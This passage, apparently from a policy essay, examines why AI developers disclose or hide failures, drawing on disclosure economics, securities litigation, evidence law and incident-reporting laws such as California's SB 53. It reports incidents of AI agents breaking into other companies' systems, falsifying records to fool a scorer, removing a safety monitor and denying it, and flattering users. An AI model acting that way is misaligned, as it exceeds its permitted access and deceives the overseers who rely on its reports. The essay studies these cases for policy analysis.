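In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that a cost of disclosure also stops the unravelling. Suppose that outsiders know the company has news, again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that disclosing it costs c. A company whose news is at the threshold t gets t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it stays silent. These are equal when t = 2c. If the cost is 0.1, the company keeps back the worst fifth of possible news. If it is 0.3, the company keeps back the worst 60%, including some news that is better than average. If it is 0.5 or more, the company discloses nothing. Smith points out that in Dye's case the threshold always lies below the average. Cost is therefore a better explanation than embarrassment when a developer withholds a favourable detail.

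Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's later result that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the company more. The cost of disclosure can also fall with time. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the original paper, suggests that this might help explain why companies report some results late. Publishing the details of a security weakness does an AI developer much less harm once somebody has repaired it.

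Publishing bad news can also put a company at a disadvantage by helping its competitors. Every company that trains chatbots could learn for free from OpenAI's finding that thumbs-up data had probably encouraged flattery. Smith observes that such disclosure can benefit others even though it hurts the company that discloses. If so, companies acting in their own interests will publish less than would be best for everyone.

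Economists often criticise Verrecchia for assuming that disclosure costs the same whatever the news. This is a serious weakness if his result is applied to AI failures, because disclosure then costs most for the failures that outsiders most need to know about. A minor fault takes a developer some staff time to write up, while a serious one may bring lawsuits, official inquiries and lost customers.

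### Testing the premises on AI developers

Outsiders usually can't tell what a developer knows about its models. Much of a model's behaviour, especially in training and internal tests, is visible only inside the company, and developers often don't know about it themselves. For weeks, Anthropic didn't know about its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. A developer that had found such a message on the first day and stayed silent would have looked the same to outsiders.

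A developer that publishes what it has searched can no longer claim ignorance of those records. Anthropic gave up that excuse when it reported how many transcripts it had searched for further break-ins. If another serious break-in came to light in those transcripts, readers would know that Anthropic had either searched badly or misled them. OpenAI took no such risk with its first six misalignment reports, because it didn't publish how many cases it had chosen them from.

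Some of a developer's statements are easier to check than others. Grossman contrasted a seller's claim that a box contains ten oranges, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". An account of what agents did on another company's servers is like the claim about oranges, while an account of what a model believed, or of how training produced its behaviour, is more like the doctor's. The unravelling argument should therefore work better for events than for causes. OpenAI's second post on GPT-4o fits this pattern, since it gives exact dates for the rollout and rollback but no figures for the reward signals that OpenAI blamed.

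Grossman suggested replacing statements that nobody can check with a warranty against some visible failure. A lawyer who can't prove his skill, for example, can agree to charge much less if he loses. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate anyone whose systems its agents damaged, which would be expensive for a careless developer. But victims would have to know which developer to ask, and the moderator of DSEwiki couldn't easily tell whose agents were filling his site.

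Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a fixed number of facts, and found that the salesman will report that many of his most favourable ones. A long incident report gives a company a similar opportunity, even if it leaves nothing out. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, includes the early warnings, but not in its introduction. And many outsiders don't know what to ask. Grossman made this point about houses, which have so many possible defects that a buyer can't list them all. Few people would have thought to ask Anthropic whether Claude had contacted the police about a murder.

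The least realistic premise is probably that outsiders punish a company for staying silent. People who use a chatbot rarely wonder what its developer failed to publish that month. A report of a failure attracts headlines, so a company may suffer more from publishing one than from saying nothing. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for its delay, but if Anthropic had never told them about the false tip, they would probably still not know about it. Governments and large business customers can more easily be sceptical, because they can ask for a record of failures before signing a contract and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

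### How listed companies handle bad news

There is little systematic evidence about AI developers' motives, but researchers have long studied how publicly traded companies handle disappointing earnings. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, examined a random sample of 93 NASDAQ companies between 1981 and 1990. They made only about one voluntary earnings disclosure for every ten quarterly announcements. Companies with good news tended to forecast annual earnings per share as a figure or a range, whereas companies with bad news tended to make statements about the current quarter that gave no figures.

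Even so, companies were more willing to volunteer bad news than good. Mary Billings of New York University reports Skinner's finding that 25% of companies facing large negative earnings news warned investors of it, while only 6% of those facing large positive news announced it early. The theories of Dye and Verrecchia predict the reverse. Skinner's explanation was that managers feared being sued for keeping quiet.

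It is less clear whether warnings prevent lawsuits. Skinner (1997), in *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, found that companies made voluntary disclosures more often in quarters that led to lawsuits than in quarters that didn't. He attributed this to the severity of the news, since managers have more reason to warn investors when the news is worse. IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011) describes a working paper by Dain Donelson of the University of Texas at Austin and others with a very different result. Companies that waited until the last few weeks of a quarter to warn investors were reportedly 45 times more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit than those that did so in the first few weeks. A difference that large suggests the two groups also differed in other ways. Donelson also conceded that researchers can't observe when a company first received the bad news.

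S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki studied this problem indirectly in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009) by examining how share prices reacted to dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. If managers release good news early and save up bad news, the bad news should surprise investors more when it comes out and move the price further. They found this pattern and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. The evidence is only suggestive, because share prices may react more strongly to bad news for other reasons.

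Their conclusion is compatible with Skinner's. Three-quarters of the companies with large bad news gave no warning, and those that did were usually anticipating an earnings report that would have exposed the problem anyway. AI developers have no equivalent report that must disclose their failures by a fixed date, so they have less reason to warn people early unless they expect a victim, a journalist or a former employee to speak first.

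Companies can also choose what else to announce alongside bad news. Furchtgott and Partnoy (2012) studied more than 1,600 companies listed in the United States between 2003 and 2009, focusing on restatements, in which a company corrects its past accounts. They found evidence that some managers released restatements together with other news to reduce the risk of lawsuits, since shareholders would then find it harder to show which news had lowered the share price. OpenAI used to hold misalignment cases for a joint report or a system card. Its stated reason was different, but the practice may also have drawn attention away from individual cases.

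One company's disclosure can prompt others. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, mention that after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries, other banks made similar announcements. OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack similarly prompted Anthropic to disclose. In Dye's terms, the admission gave outsiders reason to think that other developers had similar incidents to report, which made it harder for those developers to stay silent. It also showed Anthropic what to look for, which may have mattered more.

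### Reputation and speaking first

Smith notes that the standard theories predict fewer warnings of bad news than managers give. One likely reason is that managers care about more than the current share price and want a reputation for being forthcoming. That reputation should be especially valuable to an AI developer, because many of its most important claims are hard to check. People who have seen a developer admit failures have more reason to believe it when it reports that its models are safe to release, or that a search found no further problems.

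Concealment can damage that reputation later. Once the wiki posts came to light, OpenAI's earlier report on the Hugging Face attack became less believable, although nobody had shown any fact in it to be false. But a company suffers this damage only if what it hides sometimes comes out. A cynical company could also admit many small failures and use the trust it gained to conceal a large one. So a company's past candour is good evidence only if it has admitted failures about as damaging as the one in question.

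Psychologists have tested a more immediate benefit of disclosure in studies of "stealing thunder", which means revealing damaging information before an opponent can. In experiments with simulated trials, published in 1993, Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle found that damaging information did less harm to a side's case when its own lawyer brought it up first. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to organisations in a 2005 experiment. Participants found an organisation's spokespeople more credible if the organisation disclosed a crisis itself than if somebody else did. Those who found the spokespeople more credible also tended to regard the crisis as less severe.

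These results give a company that expects exposure good reason to speak first, but much less reason to reveal a failure that nobody else could discover, because the studies usually compare disclosure with exposure by someone else. People in an experiment also read about one crisis at one organisation, whereas the public learns about AI developers through years of news coverage, much of it from critics. If speaking first makes a crisis seem less severe, readers need to be a little wary of the effect, since Anthropic's break-ins, for example, were equally serious whoever announced them.

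### Whether alarming reports are good advertising

A report that an AI agent broke into another company's systems is also evidence that the agent is good at breaking into systems, so some people suspect that developers publish alarming incidents partly to advertise. The unravelling argument assumes that a company wants to look as good as possible to one audience, but a developer has several. Evidence of a dangerous ability may worry a regulator but impress an investor or a customer who wants a capable model. If the suspicion is right, these reports embarrass developers less than they seem to, and developers deserve less credit for candour in publishing them.

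OpenAI's handling of the wiki is hard to reconcile with this. The agents' escape methods would have made striking publicity, but the company kept quiet about them. Developers have also disclosed many failures that wouldn't impress anyone. Anthropic explained why Claude had put Thai characters into English answers, and OpenAI reported that a model had uploaded a file of its own to cite in an answer about lakes.

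Alarming reports have also caused problems for developers. After its disclosures, Anthropic faced questions from a congressman and criticism from the White House, and it restricted its own testing. The company may have gained enough admiration from investors to make up for this, but nobody has measured any such gain. A fair test would compare how quickly developers publish failures that make their models look formidable with how quickly they publish failures that make the models look foolish. OpenAI has given discovery dates for its first six reports, but six cases are too few to support a conclusion.

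A company can still describe an incident it would rather have avoided in a flattering way, so the suspicion applies more to a report's wording than to the decision to publish it. If a developer attributes an intrusion to its model's remarkable persistence, readers may overlook that somebody left a test environment connected to the internet. The admissions that deserve the most credit are therefore those that make the company look careless without making its model look powerful. A good example is OpenAI's admission that its on-call staff had seen agents misusing an internal server in June and let the test continue, which is unlikely to have helped the company sell its products.

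## How liability and legal protection affect candid reports

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, within five weeks of the company's August report. The complaint includes OpenAI's admissions about the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Much of it draws on that report and one by METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

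According to Hoefer, the facts that other developers need to prevent a repeat of a failure are also the facts that a plaintiff or prosecutor needs to prove what the company knew and when. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short.

### What plaintiffs have taken from developers' accounts

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, so what OpenAI knew before July is very important to the case. The complaint lists the warning signs from May, June and early July that OpenAI had disclosed in its report. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* takes its headline from this part of the case. The complaint also quotes METR's finding that some agents knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical".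 OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, and in doing so also supplied material for the suit.

The suit may fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls it "completely without merit", and that LASST wants a court order against further intrusions, not damages. LASST must also show that the attack injured it, and it relies on the hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. But OpenAI can't argue that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", because California law has barred developers from using that defence since January 2026. Developers can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, but this is harder if they have published a history of earlier warnings.

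ChatGPT users and their families have also drawn on OpenAI's publications in lawsuits. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a 24-year-old who died by suicide in July 2025, and its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. Both complaints quote the phrase "overly supportive but disingenuous" from OpenAI's first post about sycophancy, which used it to describe ChatGPT's answers, and present it as something OpenAI "later admitted".

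OpenAI wrote that sentence about the update of late April 2025. The update didn't exist when Lines was in crisis, and OpenAI had withdrawn it about two months before Carrier died. The *New York Times* found that an earlier version also flattered users, so the plaintiffs may be right about the model, but this sentence doesn't prove it. A vague admission can be riskier for a company than an exact one, because an admission about "GPT-4o" covers more than a year of versions rather than just the one released on 25 April, which was in use for less than a week.

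Adam Raine's parents used one of OpenAI's own published test results in their lawsuit against the company. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported that the older GPT-4o had succeeded in 100% of single-prompt tests on self-harm but only 73.5% of tests with longer conversations, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*. Publishing a comparison like this shows customers that the new model is better, but it also gives plaintiffs a measurement of how the old model performed.

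Carrier's lawyers count at least 18 related cases against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. A postmortem helps lawyers in such cases even if they never quote it, because they can use it to work out which internal documents to demand. For example, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* highlights two details from OpenAI's second GPT-4o post: the company had no test for sycophancy, and testers felt that something was off. A lawyer who read the same passages would ask for the testers' notes.

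### When an internal investigation stays secret

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including internal postmortems. To protect these documents, companies rely mainly on attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product rule, which covers documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts, so a plaintiff may still obtain an agent's logs even if a lawyer's analysis of them is protected.

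The second protection is narrow, as a case against the American bank Capital One shows. When the bank confirmed a data breach in July 2019, it already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to investigate incidents. It then hired a law firm, and the two signed a new agreement with Mandiant to do the same work but report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over (*In re Capital One*).

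The court applied a two-part test. It first asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which it clearly was. It then asked whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without any prospect of litigation, and the bank failed to show that the report would have been different. The old and new agreements described the same services. Capital One paid for the work first from a fund for "business critical" expenses and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only afterwards relabelled the cybersecurity payments as legal costs. The report also went to about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant. This wide distribution suggested that the bank needed it for ordinary business.

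Capital One objected that the ruling would push companies to stop keeping an investigator on call, or to bring in an unfamiliar one after each incident. The court answered that companies could separate the lawyers' investigation from other incident work by using different firms, instructions or teams. It cited two companies that had protected their reports. The retailer Target had run a second, unprotected investigation alongside its lawyers' one, and the credit agency Experian had withheld the full report from its own incident response team.

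This is a problem for anyone who wants AI developers to learn from failures. Google's teams write postmortems routinely, under rules set in advance, so these documents would almost certainly fail the second part of the test. Circulating a postmortem widely helps engineers but weakens the case for legal protection. A developer can follow Target and run two investigations, but it has reason to put the frankest analysis in the report that fewer engineers will read.

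A company cannot keep a postmortem confidential once it has published it. American courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence when an opponent offers them, but usually not when the company offers them in its own favour. OpenAI's report is therefore more useful in court to LASST than to OpenAI.

### Repairs and self-criticism

The law protects one part of a postmortem, the account of what will change. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might leave a hazard in place for fear that fixing it would be used as evidence of fault.

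The rule has several limits, and they matter for AI:

- A plaintiff may use a later repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.
- The rule covers only repairs made after the injury. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update before Carrier died, so in her case the withdrawal was not a later repair. In Lines's case it was.
- Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it. On that reading, a court might exclude OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy and still admit its finding that it had no such test.
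- California has its own version, which the state's supreme court held in 1974 doesn't apply to strict product liability, where a plaintiff has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Carrier and Lines both make claims of that kind in California courts.

The analysis of what went wrong, which readers value most in a postmortem, has weaker protection. In 1970 a federal court in Washington shielded a hospital's review of its own staff, and companies have since argued for a general privilege for "self-critical analysis", but courts have mostly been unreceptive. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to protect a cruise company's routine safety reviews, saying that companies have other good reasons to conduct them and rarely stop for fear of lawsuits. In 1996 a California appeals court declined to recognise the privilege because only the state's legislature can create one.

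The 1992 court's reasoning is plausible for internal reviews, which it was about, since a company that stops examining its failures will have more of them. It applies less well to publication, because a developer can learn everything it needs from an internal postmortem and avoid much of the legal risk by not publishing it.

### When lying is punishable and silence is not

The law can also make voluntary accounts more believable by punishing false ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. CNA explained in September 2026 that this could include developers that misrepresent their models' safety or make inaccurate claims about safeguards. The FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but not that the company meant to deceive them. It usually can't fine a company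 for a first deception, so the main threat is an order that exposes the company to fines if it deceives consumers again.

Securities law punishes false statements to investors, including investors in private companies. It is harder to use because the plaintiff must prove that the company lied knowingly or recklessly about something important to investors. It also covers half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead because of what they omit. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule doesn't cover "pure omissions", so a company doesn't break that rule by saying nothing on a subject, even if investors would have wanted to know.

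Neither rule clearly covers OpenAI's silence over the summer about its agents' posts on the German wiki. But OpenAI staff had probably already found those posts when the company called the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario", so that description could at least be challenged as a half-truth. A challenge would be difficult because "outlier" is partly a matter of opinion, and the challenger would have to show that the description mattered to consumers or investors. Still, OpenAI could have avoided even this small risk by publishing less, which is a perverse effect of punishing false statements but not silence.

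Staying silent about a failure is legally riskier once an official investigation is under way. Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, learned of a data breach in 2016 while the FTC was investigating an earlier one, and he helped conceal it. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and of hiding a felony. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, so employees who hide relevant failures from it may run a similar risk. The investigation doesn't oblige the companies to tell the public about those failures. But when people are injured, silence may itself be grounds for liability. Carrier and Lines both accuse OpenAI of failing to warn users of danger.

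States also have deception laws. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI under one of them, and alleges the defendants' public statements from "personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief". At the start of a case, an outside accuser can be sure of what the company said, but less sure of everything else. Readers therefore have some reason to trust exact claims in a postmortem, such as dates and the number of systems affected. They have much less reason to trust opinions hedged with "we believe" or "may have", because these are hard to prove false.

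### How other fields protect candour

Aviation, medicine and environmental regulation all offer protection to people or companies that report their own failures. Each protects something different.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff | Hospitals and other care providers | Companies and other regulated bodies |
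| Who receives the report | NASA, which has no power to punish them | Specialist patient safety organisations | The regulator itself |
| Protection | Anonymity, and no penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days | Courts generally can't demand the safety analysis or use it as evidence | Lower penalties, and usually no recommendation to prosecute |
| Main exclusions | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations | Medical records, and anything kept outside the reporting system | Serious actual harm, repeated violations, and failures that others found first |
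| What the public sees | Individual reports without names | Mostly pooled figures | The agency can release disclosures |

The aviation system was created after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground, but United warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total.

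Those numbers show that people will report mistakes if they trust the recipient, but not how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't measure how common a problem is. The penalty waiver may also attract reports from people who mainly want protection.

The patient-safety law protects a hospital's analysis of an error, but not the people involved. A hospital can examine the error with an outside organisation, and a patient who sues can still get the medical record but not the discussion of what went wrong. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and nearly all of them found it valuable. This is only moderate evidence, because it measures hospitals' opinions rather than patients' injuries. Hospitals have also fought patients over what the law covers. In 2017 Florida's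 supreme court ruled that the law didn't protect incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep.

The environmental policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. If a company discovers a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, the agency drops the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's seriousness. If the company meets every condition except regular auditing, the agency cuts that part by 75%. In either case, the agency can still recover money the company saved by breaking the rules. By late 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

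Research on this policy is the most useful for judging a similar policy for AI. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that companies mostly disclosed minor violations, often of record-keeping rules, whereas the agency's inspections found more serious ones. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently received attention from regulators. Lower penalties seem to lead companies to report small failures, but they seem to report larger ones when they expect somebody to find them anyway.

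### Safe harbours for AI developers

A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties if it reports its own failure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed one that would shield developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith, so that they would lose money by staying silent. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published on 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, also recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage "candid, early reporting", alongside broader reporting duties and independent investigations.

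Legal protection for candid reports can also shield negligence. A developer could test dangerous agents carelessly, report the damage promptly and escape the consequences, while a victim could lose the best evidence of what the company knew. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a developer's other obligations.

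Supporters usually reply by excluding grave or deliberate conduct from protection, as the aviation and environmental schemes do. That works reasonably well for a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, but it is harder to apply to a company that made a series of decisions. OpenAI chose to launch its sycophantic update despite its testers' doubts, and its on-call staff let the cybersecurity test continue in June. Both decisions were deliberate, though nobody has shown that anyone intended the harm. Limiting the exclusion to intended harm would exclude almost nothing, but extending it to choices like these would leave developers still afraid to disclose what they knew beforehand.

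The environmental agency's conditions roughly indicate which AI disclosures might qualify for a safe harbour. OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack would probably fail, because Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion and the harm was serious. OpenAI's first six misalignment reports would all have missed a 21-day deadline, since the quickest took 38 days. Anthropic's disclosure of its false tip to the Philadelphia police might have qualified, because the company told the police nine days after finding it. OpenAI could also have qualified by telling the wiki's moderator and a regulator in early July what its agents had done. A safe harbour could have made the most difference in the wiki case, which was fairly minor and which the company had probably found before outsiders identified its agents.

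NASA's kind of anonymity would be hard for AI labs to copy. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and anyone who read about an agent taking over a particular kind of internal server could probably guess which lab it was. Anonymity might help individual employees more, because an engineer who reported a near miss to an outside body could stay anonymous among thousands of staff, at least if many people knew about the event.

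A pilot scheme would also have to protect developers from something they fear. A regulator can waive its own penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation under a new California law for large AI companies, according to CNA. But it can't cancel a wrongful death claim, and it couldn't have stopped LASST from suing. Only legislation could keep a developer's report out of court, as the 2005 law does for hospitals. Legislators could limit that protection to the company's analysis and leave its logs and other original records available to victims. They should also keep the existing penalties for lying. Knowingly making an important false statement to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

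Nobody has measured how much the fear of lawsuits now suppresses AI disclosures. OpenAI published its August 2026 report while it already faced many lawsuits over ChatGPT, so this fear doesn't always prevent disclosure. It may affect what companies say and leave out more than whether they publish. For example, OpenAI's report doesn't explain why staff let the June test continue, which a plaintiff trying to prove negligence would want to know. Lawyers may have had nothing to do with that omission, since OpenAI says its review is unfinished. OpenAI would have less reason to leave the explanation out of a confidential report to a regulator that couldn't be used in civil suits, but the public might never read that report.

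## Legal duties to report AI incidents

A developer can reduce its legal risk by leaving a failure out of its public accounts, but a few governments now require developers to report the worst failures to them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply.

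Each regime has a reporting threshold, the level of harm or risk at which the duty to report begins. The table shows the rules as of December 2026. Both the American states and the EU identify advanced models partly by the number of calculations used to train them. The figure 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code of practice |
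|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | August 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large developers of similar models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Providers of AI for listed uses or in regulated products | Developers of such general-purpose models that have signed |
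| Threshold | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Closely modelled on California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
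| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether internal use was involved | Similar to California's | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | A first report may be incomplete; the provider must then investigate | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model, response and root cause |
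| What the public sees | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report | Nothing required | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by national law | None of its own |

The EU can impose much larger fines than US states can. A fine of 3% of yearly turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The code of practice has no penalties, but a developer that refuses to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must still report serious incidents under the AI Act and show that it complies in some other way.

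### What California requires

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines this as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, when a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
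- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce it.

Only the rule on deception covers anything like a near miss, since the others apply after somebody has been hurt or the damage is enormous. The legislature also weakened the bill before passing it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final version removed requirements to report code theft and cut fines for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million.

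SB 53 requires the report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, identify the people affected, disclose what it knew beforehand or promise any change. It may amend the report if it learns more, but isn't required to. OpenAI's first post on GPT-4o, which critics called thin, covered more of the seven points of a complete account than SB 53 requires.

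The 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" a critical safety incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law does not define "discovers". If staff find a problem before senior managers hear of it, as may have happened with the German wiki, a company might argue that the 15 days began only when those managers understood what had happened. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it investigates possible incidents and then determines whether they meet the legal criteria, so the company initially decides whether it has anything to report.

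SB 53 has another gap in enforcement. Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to those that, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

SB 53 could also make voluntary accounts more believable. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements, whether in a blog post or a filing, about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. The ban does little to make accounts of ordinary failures more reliable, because a false statement about a model flattering its users, for example, would rarely concern catastrophic risk.

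### The Hugging Face incident under these rules

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later asked his office about the limits of SB 53. A spokesperson replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

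Three of SB 53's four categories clearly don't fit. Nobody is known to have stolen a model's weights, died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but that category covers only cases where somebody is physically hurt.

Snow's conclusion is less certain for deception. The agents tried to falsify their own records to fool the scorer during a test, but that test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the law's exception for tests may not apply. It is hard to say whether their behaviour showed a "materially increased" risk of a catastrophe on the scale defined in the law. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised cyberattack arguably did, but METR saw only small, obvious attempts to falsify records.

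METR published its findings 16 days after Snow spoke. California could reasonably have reconsidered the question then, but Mission Local's later reporting contains no sign that it did.

OpenAI's incident of 6 October 2026 fits the rule on deception better. During real internal coding work, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor and told the user that it hadn't. It is again unclear whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If regulators decide that it didn't, the rule will cover very few incidents before a disaster. The public can't find out from California whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

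State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but his complaint about the present threshold is sound. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the incident, which the state's AI reporting law didn't require anyone to report. The suit relies on a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

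OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the incident, as GovAI notes. It may not have thought it had a legal duty to do so, since its governance framework also provides for reports under voluntary commitments and for other outreach that seems advisable. But the code of practice gives a strong reason to report, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if they don't cause death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. The five-day limit starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July.

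The case under the AI Act alone is weaker. The agents disrupted a company that hosts AI models, which is probably not critical infrastructure, and any claim of serious harm to property would be debatable. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, would count if OpenAI had put it on the European market by then. The Commission also couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models in July, because that power began on 2 August.

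Reporting the incident under the EU rules wouldn't necessarily have led to an investigation like METR's. GovAI points out that the rules don't require an independent external investigation or oblige developers to share lessons with one another.

### The GPT-4o update as a test case

None of these rules applied in April 2025, when OpenAI released its sycophantic update. If the company released the same update in early 2027, New York's law would be in effect.

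California's SB 53 might not count GPT-4o as a frontier model. Shortly after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts believed only a few models exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and may well fall below the threshold, although SB 53 also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning. The Carnegie Endowment also warned that models below the threshold aren't necessarily safe, citing DeepSeek's models, which US government tests had found far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

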